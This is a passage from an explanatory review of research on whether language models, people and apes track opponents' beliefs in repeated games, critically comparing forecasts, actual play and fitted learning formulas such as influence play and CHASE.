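| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, could predict its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors but did no better than random play, within the margin of error. Random play is the equilibrium in this game, and some game theorists would say that an AI system ought to play it because nobody can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this protects a player against the worst possible opponent, whereas language models mostly deal with people and programs that play imperfectly.

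The gap remained even when the researchers removed the need for prediction by telling a newer model, Llama 3 70B, exactly what its partner was about to play. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising the score. The simple program did better (0.083), though it had to discover the partner's habit and the payoffs for itself. Removing the payoff table from Llama 3's prompt reduced its regret from 0.153 to 0.103. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over long prompts, which would be an auxiliary demand.

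GPT-4 had shown a similar gap in a coordination game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play a game where both players score only if they choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they coordinated in only half of the rounds. But when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choices, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When they had it make a prediction before every choice, it also started alternating from round 5. Riemer and colleagues tried the same prompt on their open models and still found a large gap.

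*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have it but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the right information without connecting it to its choice. GPT-4's improvement suggests that it had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. Llama 3 still made mistakes after it was told the answer, so those mistakes can't come from a failure to predict. Something went wrong between the prediction and the move.

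The reasoning model, by contrast, exploited the partner slightly better than the simple program did, but predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves when asked. It would have done much worse by following those predictions. In rock-paper-scissors, it did worse than the simple program against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the model's own earlier moves, with a regret of 0.906 compared with 0.224. It handled the same kind of partner easily in the coordination game. We therefore can't infer good play from good predictions, or vice versa.

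### What the functional view gives up

Riemer and colleagues don't require a player to have an explicit model of its partner. A model-based learner predicts what will happen and chooses accordingly, while a model-free learner learns directly how much reward each action brings in each situation. Either kind can produce the same behaviour, so Riemer and colleagues see no reason to include the mechanism in the definition of the ability. Sceptics similarly argue that any mindreader could be matched by a behaviour-reader that acts the same way, and on the functional view both count equally as having the ability.

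That is sensible if we want to know whether a model is ready to tutor a student or negotiate on someone's behalf, but it means giving up any claim about beliefs. By this definition, the simple learning program has far more theory of mind than Llama 2, although the program's table contains only moves and payoffs. A partner that always plays rock has no beliefs to track. A high score for functional theory of mind is evidence that a player adapts well, though the name can suggest more than that.

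The two kinds of learner are equivalent in the behaviour they can produce in principle, but this equivalence doesn't cover what they will learn from limited experience. In the earlier matching pennies example, the opponent changes sides after seeing a record of past moves. A model-free learner has to learn this from similar cases, whereas a belief tracker can get it right the first time. How a player handles a new situation can therefore be evidence about its mechanism, even if its play in familiar situations isn't.

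A mathematical result also challenges the idea that good players don't need models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can flexibly achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the same question for agents that aren't told which task they face, and so have to carry this information in memory. If the environment includes other players, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions must be able to predict them. But the theorem applies to agents that succeed at many goals, and a player in matching pennies has only one. Even where it applies, a model of what others will do need not include what they believe.

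### A game in which the opponent's beliefs are known

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, complain that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. The hide-and-seek benchmark that Xie and colleagues built separates some of these. It treats a round of play as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → move → payoff

The history is every move and payoff so far. The forecast is the probability that the opponent will choose a particular option next. The seeker's best response is to choose the option the opponent is more likely to choose, and the hider's is to avoid it. A player can make a mistake at any of these steps.

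The opponents are six computer programs. Three are simple. One chooses at random with a bias, one learns which of its own moves have succeeded, and one repeats its move after a win and changes it after a loss ("win-stay, lose-shift"). The other three form beliefs about the player. The zero-order opponent estimates how often the player chooses each option. The first-order opponent assumes that the player is making such estimates about *it*, and predicts the player's move on that basis. The second-order opponent allows for the possibility that the player uses first-order reasoning.

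Because the opponents are programs, Xie and colleagues can read the opponents' beliefs directly instead of estimating them by fitting a statistical model to their choices. In every round, they know the probability *b* that the opponent assigns to the player choosing left, and the probability *q* that the opponent will choose left. If the opponent is a hider that expects the seeker to look on the left, *b* is above one half and *q* is below it.

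They use three kinds of test:

- In live play, the model usually plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent in each role. It gains or loses one point per round, so the score for a match lies between −50 and +50.
- With fixed histories, the model sees the record of a match and has to state *q*, *b* or both. Its answers can't influence what happens next, so every model faces the same evidence.
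- With supplied information, the model also receives something that is normally hidden, such as the opponent's type or its current belief.

Xie and colleagues score forecasts and belief reports by their average squared error. A report that is off by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. They compare this average with the error from always guessing 50%.

### Higher earnings without accurate beliefs

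Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of the best reply to the opponent's next move. Against the second-order opponent, its average score rose from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider and from −13.5 to +2.3 as seeker. A player that flips a coin averages 0, so the model could have made nearly all of this gain just by becoming harder to predict, without understanding the opponent any better.

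Another version of the model, trained to state the opponent's strategy and next move as well, also earned more in both roles. Its belief reports were still worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.0161 compared with 0.0105. Further training on the opponents' actual beliefs reduced the error only to about 0.015. These belief tests used just six histories of ten rounds each, and Xie and colleagues couldn't fully confirm that the saved version they tested for beliefs was the one that had played the matches.

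They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the opponent's move, naming the best response and playing it. After this training, the model averaged +38.3 as seeker against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent, winning about 88% of rounds. Against the second-order opponent it averaged +1.0, or 51% of rounds. Against GPT-5.4, the model lost by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider. There was no matching test of the model before the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the +38.3 is due to it.

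The win-stay, lose-shift opponent is a poor test of insight. Suppose a seeker ignores it and alternates between left and right. If the seeker finds the opponent in one round, the opponent has lost, so it moves to the other side, where the seeker looks next. If the seeker misses in the first round, the opponent stays where it is and the seeker finds it in the second. The seeker then wins every later round, as long as the opponent follows its habit strictly. Alternating works equally well for a hider. A player can therefore score at least +48 without representing anything about the opponent. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model with no special training, scored exactly +48 in all 20 of its matches in one of the roles, but it averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against the second-order opponent.

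Training a model to make forecasts worked better, as long as the model was given the opponent's type and settings. With this information, training reduced the error of Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts of *q* from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. In a later test, withholding the information raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the information missing from half of the examples gave an error 32% lower than the same amount of training with it always present. Forecasts improved for the first- and second-order opponents but got worse for the zero-order opponent.

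Xie and colleagues also tried a structured prompt in which the model must name the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and state the best response before playing. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 points more per match as hider against the second-order opponent (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As seeker it scored only 1.7 more, which could be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-32B playing win-stay, lose-shift, the prompt lowered its score by 26.8 points per match as seeker and 31.9 as hider.

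A model can fill in such a form without reasoning from one answer to the next. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's "best response" was correct for its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. In both roles it usually named the opposite of its predicted move, which is right for a hider and wrong for a seeker. Training can make the answers consistent without making them accurate. In one run, the answers agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were worse than a constant guess (0.117 compared with 0.078).

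### Using a belief and working one out

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the benchmark, to test the ability to use a belief separately from the ability to infer one. They took 54 decisions from six recorded matches. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 cases (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 (96.3%) when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual belief. Its choices were worse with beliefs taken from other matches than with its own estimates, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief and not merely on having a number in the prompt.

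This shows that GPT-5.4 can use a belief it has been given. But as Xie and colleagues point out, a simple rule is enough for that. If a hider expects the seeker to look on the left, it will probably go right, so the seeker should go right too. In the notation used earlier for the behaviour-reading twin, the researchers supplied *b*, and the model only had to choose a move based on it. A mindreader in a real game also has to work out *b* from the history.

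GPT-5.4 did badly at that step. In a separate set of 24 matches, it had to estimate the opponent's belief from the history, without knowing the opponent's type or rules. Its squared error was 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for a constant guess, so its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points and the constant guess by about 11. Asking it to report the opponent's belief along with its forecast didn't reliably improve the forecast.

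This result shows that GPT-5.4's estimates were too inaccurate to count as reliable belief tracking, but the model may still have had some idea of what the opponent believed. The opponents' beliefs were usually close to 50%, so always guessing 50% was hard to beat. A model that noticed which way a belief was leaning, but exaggerated how far, could easily do worse.

When GPT-5.4 received the opponent's exact rules and kept its own running record of the opponent's state, it got *q* almost exactly right in 52 of 54 cases, so the calculation itself wasn't the difficulty. The histories were also informative. A predictor trained on other matches made forecasts from the same observations with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, though the predictor, unlike GPT-5.4, had practised this task.

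GPT-5.4 also acted consistently on its forecasts in a small pilot, where every choice was the right response to the probability it had just stated. Its weakness was in forecasting accurately from the history, whereas Llama 2 made excellent forecasts but did not act on them. The opponents partly explain the difference, because a partner that always plays rock is easy to forecast, while a second-order opponent keeps changing in response to the player.

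### Newer models and other games

All the hide-and-seek results come from one game with two options. Most training runs were done only once, and the key tests of GPT-5.4 used 6 or 24 matches of ten rounds. GPT-5.4 reported its beliefs in thinking mode but played its live matches with the structured prompt in non-thinking mode, so we can't combine the two into a single account of how it plays. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and there seem to be no published results for its successors on this benchmark.

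A test with only two options may make a model look better at acting on its forecasts than it is. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used three open models' internal activity and stated estimates to assess what the models had worked out about an opponent's strategy. In about 95% of games, the best response to the estimate taken from internal activity would have earned more than the model's own play. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated estimate and action largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

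Sobotka and colleagues also found a case in which good choices didn't accompany good estimates of the opponent. They told the models that the opponent was one of two types and varied how hard it was to tell which. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where their internal activity revealed least about the opponent's type. They may have gone straight from the history and payoffs to a move, but this isn't certain because the versions also differed in how much information the prompt contained.

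*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, on richer tasks in a simulated house where teammates have different private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of questions about their teammates' knowledge correctly, but no model completed any task in all three attempts. Those two results use different standards, but the gap is still wide when each attempt is counted separately, with the models completing about 5% of the hard tasks.

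However, Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that such models had already failed. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of the standard tasks but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures. The size and even the direction of the gap depend on the choice of tasks.

Success in a team need not come from anticipating a partner either. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) compared ways of giving AI agents information about their partners in a shared physical task. The agents improved mainly by reacting to shared information about their partner's state, and explicit predictions of what the partner would do didn't reliably help further.

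Reasoning more about a partner can make play worse. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that agents can coordinate badly when their depths of reasoning are mismatched, because one may reason too little or too much about the other. Suppose two people are walking towards each other in a corridor, and the first goes straight on without thinking about the second. If the second expects the first to see the danger and step aside, and so goes straight on too, they collide. The second would have stepped aside if they had simply expected the first to keep going. A low score, like a high one, therefore doesn't prove whether a player is thinking about its partner's mind.

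## What statistical models fitted to play can show

Two players with the same score have rarely made the same moves in the same order, so many psychologists and neuroscientists look for evidence of reasoning in the sequence of choices. They write several ways of playing as formulas, find which formula best predicts a player's next move from the moves so far, and treat that formula as a description of how the player was thinking. The method needs only a record of play, so it works equally well for a person, a chimpanzee or a language model.

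### Three formulas for one game

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wins by working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't. The employee is therefore like the matcher in matching pennies, and can win half the rounds by flipping a coin, whatever the employer does. The employer's payoffs are lopsided. Sohail and colleagues' formulas imply that, in their version, the employer should inspect only if it thinks the employee will work less than one time in five.

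They compared three ways for the employee to learn:

- *Reinforcement learning* keeps a value *V* for each of the employee's own actions and no estimate of the employer at all. After each round, the value of the action just taken moves towards the result: *V* ← *V* + η(*R* − *V*). *R* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the learning rate η sets how far the value moves.
- *Fictitious play* keeps a running estimate *p* of the chance that the employer will inspect: *p* ← *p* + η(*I* − *p*), where *I* is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not. The employee works when *p* is above one half.
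- *Influence play* adds the effect of the employee's last move on the employer's next one: *p* ← *p* + η(*I* − *p*) − κ(*W* − *w*). *W* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, and *w* is how likely the employer thought that was. If the employee works when the employer didn't expect it, the employer should relax, so *p* falls. With κ at zero, this is just fictitious play.

The employee can't see *w* and has to infer it from *p*. An employer who seems inclined to inspect presumably doesn't expect much work. In the simplest case, *w* = 1/5 − (1/5) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so *w* is one fifth when *p* is one half.

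Hampton and colleagues devised the influence formula. According to *The social brain*, a review of research on social cognition, it accounted for people's play in this game better than the two simpler formulas did. Sohail and colleagues call the estimate in fictitious play a "first-order belief", but it is an estimate of what the employer will do, and only the influence formula has a term for what the employer believes.

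### Three rounds by hand

Suppose η is 0.5, κ is 0.4, and both values and *p* start at 0.5. In round 1, the employee works and the employer inspects. Reinforcement learning raises the value of working to 0.75 and leaves shirking at 0.5, so it predicts more work. Fictitious play raises *p* to 0.75 and also predicts more work. Influence play lowers *p* to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.43, so it predicts that the employee will shirk.

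| Round | What happened | Reinforcement learning (work / shirk) | Fictitious play (*p*) | Influence play (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked, inspected | 0.75 / 0.50: work | 0.75: work | 0.43: shirk |
| 2 | Worked, inspected | 0.88 / 0.50: work | 0.88: work | 0.42: shirk |
| 3 | Shirked, not inspected | 0.88 / 0.75: work | 0.44: shirk | 0.32: shirk |

Reinforcement learning and fictitious play begin to differ after round 3. In reinforcement learning, working still has a higher value than shirking because it has been rewarded twice and shirking only once. In fictitious play, one round without an inspection halves the estimated chance of an inspection.

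We can compare the formulas by the probability each gives to the employee's actual moves. A common rule is P(work) = 1/(1 + e^(−*bd*)), where *d* is how much more often working should win than shirking, according to the formula, and *b* is how consistently the player follows the better option. Suppose *b* is 2 and the employee shirks in round 4. Reinforcement learning gives the moves in rounds 2 to 4 (work, shirk, shirk) a probability of 0.087, fictitious play 0.075 and influence play 0.169. Choosing by coin flip would give them 0.125.

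Influence play fits best, but it has three adjustable numbers and the coin has none. For each adjustable number, the Akaike criterion described earlier subtracts one from the logarithm of the probability. Even a formula that predicted all three moves with certainty would score only 2.1 higher than the coin before the penalty, which is 3. Researchers therefore use long games, typically 150 rounds. Other criteria include the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty grows with the amount of data, and leave-one-out scores, which estimate how well a formula predicts choices it wasn't fitted to.

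The differences can be small even then. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, had 122 people, 49 of them with brain damage, play the inspection game. The average BIC, where lower is better, was 306.3 for influence play, 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. A gap of one or two points can add up over 122 people, but it is almost no evidence of how any one of them was thinking.

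### Recursive models

Influence play stops at what the employer expects. Recursive models go on to what the employer thinks the employee expects, and so on. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) use rock-paper-scissors to explain their recursive model in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. If Sally has been playing paper, a level-0 Sally will probably play it again. A level-1 Anne expects this and plays scissors. A level-2 Sally expects scissors and plays rock.

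In the CHASE model, a player also estimates which level the opponent is using. The player starts with a probability for each level and, after every move, multiplies each probability by the chance that an opponent at that level would have made that move. The player then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, uses them to forecast the opponent's next move, and best responds to that forecast.

In rock-paper-scissors, though, each level has a much simpler description. Level 1 plays whatever beats the opponent's recent favourite. Level 2 plays whatever its own recent favourite would beat. At level 3, Anne expects rock and plays paper, which amounts to copying the opponent's recent favourite. A player could follow any of these rules without thinking about beliefs. A player that tried all three and kept whichever was winning would also seem to adjust its depth of reasoning to the opponent. This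 is another case of the behaviour-reading twin, and it is simple enough that a player could have found it by chance.

Researchers also estimate levels from games that players play only once. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) asked each of six language models 100 times to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Models trained to reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, had higher estimated levels than standard models. But the level assigned to an answer depends on the theory. A level-2 player who thinks everyone else is at level 1 picks 22.2. In the cognitive hierarchy version, a level-2 player may think that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and so expect an average of 40 and pick 26.7.

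The estimate can also vary widely from game to game. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, fitted a similar model to language models' choices in 13 games. The average estimated depth for o1 was 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.07 in a game where private gain conflicts with the common good. One possible reason is that the method assumes players care only about their own points. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so anyone who reasons even one step should defect. A player that cooperates on principle will therefore look as if it isn't reasoning at all.

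### Apes who may have thought they were cooperating

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, applied the method to 39 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans, two kinds of macaque, mangabeys and lemurs. A familiar keeper hid food in one hand, and the animal got the food if it chose that hand. A computer program told the keeper which hand to use. There were three programs, each playing sessions of up to 60 rounds:

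- One chose at random but favoured one hand 65% of the time.
- One tracked which hand the animal had been choosing and put the food in the other.
- One assumed that the animal was tracking the keeper in the same way, and tried to outwit it.

Devaine and colleagues then compared ten formulas, six of which they counted as theory of mind. The probability that an animal was using one of those six averaged 0.25 for mangabeys and 0.81 for chimpanzees. Across species, this probability rose with brain volume (r = 0.75) but not with group size. The choices of monkeys and lemurs mostly fitted reinforcement learning or win-stay, lose-shift. Those of the great apes best fitted a *cooperative* kind of influence play, in which the animal expects the keeper to put the food where the animal last looked.

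The scores are evidence in the other direction. On average the animals beat the biased program but lost to the other two, and species with larger brains did worse overall. Devaine and colleagues suggest that the apes saw the keeper, who fed them every day, as a partner. An ape that expects help will keep returning to the same hand, and a competitive program can exploit that.

The explanation is plausible, but the fit can't confirm it. An ape with a habit of repeating its last choice would also keep returning to the same hand, and none of the ten formulas describes such a habit. Cooperative influence play may have fit best because it was the closest of the ten to that habit. Devaine and colleagues generated play from each formula and checked that their method identified the right one, but this check can't detect a missing formula.

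They also concede that a weighted sum of past moves can imitate their mindreading programs with up to about 80% accuracy. They argue that differences in memory or attention are unlikely to explain the results, because all the species met the same training standard and drew on similar numbers of past rounds. With only four to nine animals per species, one individual can strongly affect a species' result. In an earlier conference abstract from the project, San‑Galli and Devaine (2014) reported that performance varied more between individuals than between species.

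### Language models as employees

Sohail and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind on language models, with 2,099 agents and 251 people. Each agent was a separate run of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek or Gemini 2.0 Flash, all models from 2025 or earlier. In the inspection game, 399 agents and 67 people each played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was a program that used influence play. In some runs, the researchers prompted the language model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, got only the ordinary prompt.

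Alongside the three learning formulas, Sohail and colleagues included an employee that works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. As a second test, they had each winning formula play by itself, with the settings that best fitted the player, and checked whether it behaved like the player.

| Player | Winning formula | Rounds won | Worked: real / simulated | Switched: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
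| People | Influence | 54.5% | 33.6% / 35.2% | 45.5% / 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | Influence | 53.3% | 34.3% / 32.4% | 53.1% / 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement | 37.1% | 4.8% / 59.1% | 4.4% / 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence | 55.6% | 46.6% / 43.6% | 69.6% / 68.7% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement | 35.9% | 1.4% / 66.2% | 0.4% / 6.6% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious | 50.2% | 39.6% / 34.2% | 39.3% / 39.6% |
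| Gemini, predicting first | Influence | 44.8% | 23.4% / 26.1% | 22.3% / 29.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini won only about 28% of rounds, and no learning formula beat the fixed rate.

The best-fitting formula can describe a player badly, as DeepSeek's result shows. DeepSeek shirked almost every time, even though the employer learned to inspect. Reinforcement learning still fit DeepSeek's choices best of the four formulas compared, and its fit score implies that it gave DeepSeek's next choice a probability of about 95% on average. A high probability is easy to reach when the player nearly always repeats itself and the formula sees the real history before each prediction. When the formula had to play from its own history, it learned to work and did so 66% of the time. So DeepSeek wasn't learning from its rewards in the way the formula describes.

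Influence play reproduced how often people worked, switched and won, but gave their actual choices an average probability of only about 54%. It beat the fixed rate by 60 units of log probability, a little over twice the standard error. This is modest evidence that people's individual moves follow the formula.

GPT-5's mismatch is in switching between working and shirking, the behaviour that should have been the best evidence for its winning formula. Hsieh and colleagues treat this switching as a marker of theory of mind in this game because it keeps changing what the employer expects. GPT-5 switched in 53% of rounds, but the formula switched in only 43%. A player that chose at random but worked as often as GPT-5 did would switch in about 45% of rounds, slightly more than the formula.

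When GPT-4.1 predicted first, it switched 70% of the time, and influence play reproduced this rate closely. But the part of the formula that represents the employer's beliefs makes the employee less likely to repeat its last move, and a habit of alternating would do the same. Again, no formula on the list describes a plain habit. Alternating can also win without any insight, as it did against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent in the hide-and-seek benchmark.

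### What asking for a prediction changed

Sohail and colleagues tested three language models with and without the extra question, and all three won more rounds when they predicted first. The best-fitting formula also moved up to influence play in two of them and to fictitious play in DeepSeek. They conclude that the question raised performance by improving the models' reasoning about what the employer would do.

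The figures for DeepSeek and Gemini suggest a simpler explanation, which is that both earned more because they had been doing so badly before. An employer learns to inspect an employee that always shirks, so any break in that pattern helps the employee. DeepSeek rose to 50.2%, about what it would have earned by choosing at random, and Gemini stayed below that despite being classed as a second-order mindreader. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse.

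In rock-paper-scissors, the same question changed the formula that best fit DeepSeek's play from CHASE to fictitious play, which is less sophisticated. We might expect this shift from a question about what the opponent will do next that doesn't mention what the opponent believes. DeepSeek's overall score barely changed, though it did less badly against the more sophisticated opponents, so a more sophisticated best-fitting formula doesn't imply better play.

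### GPT-5 against people at rock-paper-scissors

The rock-paper-scissors opponents were programs reasoning at level 0, 1 or 2. Each block of play lasted 40 rounds, and a win was worth one point. GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. Its average score per round rose by 0.057 with each step up in the opponent's level, while people's fell by 0.032, so its lead grew by about 0.18 points a round from level 0 to level 2.

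The contest wasn't quite equal, because GPT-5 could see a list of the last ten rounds and take as long as it liked, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory. Still, GPT-5 clearly found the patterns in its opponents' play. The question is whether it did so by working out how deeply those opponents were reasoning.

Sohail and colleagues used CHASE to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's level. By this measure, GPT-5 usually responded at the right level to all three opponents, while people did so reliably only against level 0. But these estimates show what a CHASE player would have believed after the same moves, not what GPT-5 represented. A different recursive model, ToMk, was the better model of GPT-5's play because it fitted about as well as CHASE with fewer adjustable parameters. The main analysis also left out 45% of trials across the groups because CHASE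 didn't favour any one level strongly enough.

If the estimates capture the ability that wins the game, players who responded at the right level more often should have scored higher. Sohail and colleagues calculated six correlations between how often players did this and how well they scored, and none was reliable after correction for multiple tests. The largest was 0.18, and one of the two for GPT-5 was slightly negative. GPT-5's runs may have been too similar to one another for a correlation to show up, but people vary a good deal, and the correlations for people weren't reliable either.

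The estimates for people also differ between studies. Buergi and colleagues found that 79% of their participants could reason deeply enough to beat a level-2 opponent. In Sohail and colleagues' online sample, the same model put only 80 of 184 people (43%) in that category. The studies recruited participants differently and had them play different amounts, so each figure may be right for its own group, but neither seems to hold for people in general.

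Another problem is that each person met all three opponents in turn, whereas each language-model run met only one. To fit the formulas, Sohail and colleagues joined three runs into one composite "participant". This is a reasonable way to estimate the settings, because they found that shuffling the runs made no significant difference to the estimates, and the formulas carry nothing over from one opponent to the next. But no GPT-5 agent had to detect a change of opponent. The runs show that GPT-5 can settle on a good response to an opponent that stays at one level, which is less than most people mean by adapting.

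### Trying the formula on a new opponent

Relative fit shows which of the listed formulas best predicts the next move given the real history. Simulation is a harder test because the formula has to produce the whole pattern of play by itself. In Buergi and colleagues' study of people, players gradually moved towards the right response to each opponent. Simulated CHASE players did the same, but players simulated from the rival formulas didn't. This is better evidence for CHASE than its lower error alone, but it can't exclude a formula nobody simulated, such as one that tries three simple rules and keeps the one that works best.

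A new opponent can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same play in all the earlier games. Suppose researchers fit the influence play model to GPT-4.1's choices in the ordinary inspection game and fix the settings. They then tell GPT-4.1 that the employer can no longer see whether it works. An influence player should stop trying to shape the employer's expectations, so the last term of the formula drops out and its play should become fictitious play. A player that alternates out of habit will keep alternating. The researchers can write down both predictions before the first round.

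One experiment on people comes close to this. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people played against mindreading programs. Those who believed they were playing against each other won, while those who believed they were gambling as in a casino lost to the same programs. A player that learned only from its own wins and losses should have done equally well in both cases. Another possible explanation is that people try harder when they think they have a human rival. If so, they should do better at any game presented with the same story, including one in which the rival's beliefs make no difference.

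## Playing differently against humans, machines and copies of oneself

The casino story changed what people believed about their opponents, but the programs they played against stayed the same. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing one phrase in the prompt. If a model guesses one number against "humans" and another against "AI models like you", it may seem to have beliefs about humans, about machines and even about itself.

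### Kim's self-awareness index

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) built an "AI Self-Awareness Index" on this idea. Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play "guess two-thirds of the average", a game in which each further step of reasoning lowers the guess from 33 towards 0. In the prompt, Kim named the game, asked for reasoning before the guess, and described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials.

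A model counted as self-aware if its median guess was significantly lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher for "AI models like you" than for "other AI models". Twenty-one of the 28 models qualified. They typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against both groups of AI models. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median guess was 50 however its opponents were described.

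There is a good case for Kim's interpretation, which attributes only a functional kind of self-awareness to the models, not conscious experience. A model that merely recited the equilibrium would guess 0 against everyone, as GPT-4.1 nano usually did. The three prompts differed only in how they labelled the opponents, so the label must have caused the difference in guesses. To respond sensibly to "like you", a model needs some estimate of its own reasoning. The median gap of zero doesn't refute this, because twelve of the models already had a median guess of 0 against "other AI models" and couldn't go lower. Averages could still fall, and 20 of the 21 models guessed lower on average against models like themselves. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 5.10 against other AI models and 0.86 against models like itself.

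But a model can qualify as self-aware even if it treats the last two labels identically. It would qualify, for example, if it assumed that machines are more rational than people and assumed nothing about itself.

The rule for qualifying also affects the evidence that models rank themselves highest. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly distinguished humans (median 16) from other AI models (10), but it failed because its median for "like you" was 10.5. Among the 21 models left after such exclusions, medians were on average 1.15 points lower for "like you" than for "other AI models" (p = 0.004). Across all 28 models, the average difference was only 0.45, which could easily be chance. Most of the change comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median rose from 3 for "other AI models" to 15 for "like you". Kim attributes this to the model's small size, which may be right, but a test of whether models rank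 themselves highest shouldn't exclude those that don't.

### Other labels, and a game where they shouldn't matter

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 guessing games that earlier researchers had run with people. The prompt described the opponents as the kind of people who had taken part in the original study, so the models' guesses can be compared with what such people actually guessed. The table covers three games with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average guess.

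| Opponents | Real average | Two-thirds of it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, as they should have. But they also guessed lower against the students of various faculties than against the economics students, although the real economics students guessed lower. The fifth model, GPT-4o mini, made the same mistake. The prompt's wording may be responsible, since in at least one game it added that the economics students had no formal training in game theory.

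The models mostly guessed lower than people had, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated. But a lower guess isn't necessarily better, since Llama's guess of 2.8 against the students of various faculties was furthest from the winning number. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, quotes the researchers' caution that "strong performance in a task does not necessarily imply human-like cognition".

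The two-player games are more revealing because the lower guess always wins. If one player guesses 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and the target 16.7, which is closer to 10. A guess of 0 therefore can't lose, so the best choice doesn't depend on what the opponent thinks. Yet changing the opponent's label from students to a conference audience lowered the average guesses of all five models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's falling from 22.6 to 5.5. None of the models' explanations mentioned that 0 is safe against anyone.

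One reason may be that the prompt told the model it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that guesses lower among experts may simply be playing the part of an expert.

Larger models were also more sensitive to these labels. In the two-player game, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 40.2 against students and 39.1 against the conference audience, while one with 405 billion averaged 30.7 and 8.4. All the opponents in these prompts were people, so Kim's finding that more advanced models respond more strongly to labels could be part of a general trend unrelated to self-awareness.

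*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) compared "yourself" with other labels for the opponent in the two-thirds game. It measured how many steps of reasoning eight models wrote before their final answer, up to a maximum of 10. OpenAI's o3 averaged 2.3 steps against a human, 9.6 against a language model, and 10 against both an expert and itself. All eight models scored 10 against "yourself", but five also scored 10 against an expert. For those five, the result is no evidence that "yourself" meant anything more than "a very good player".

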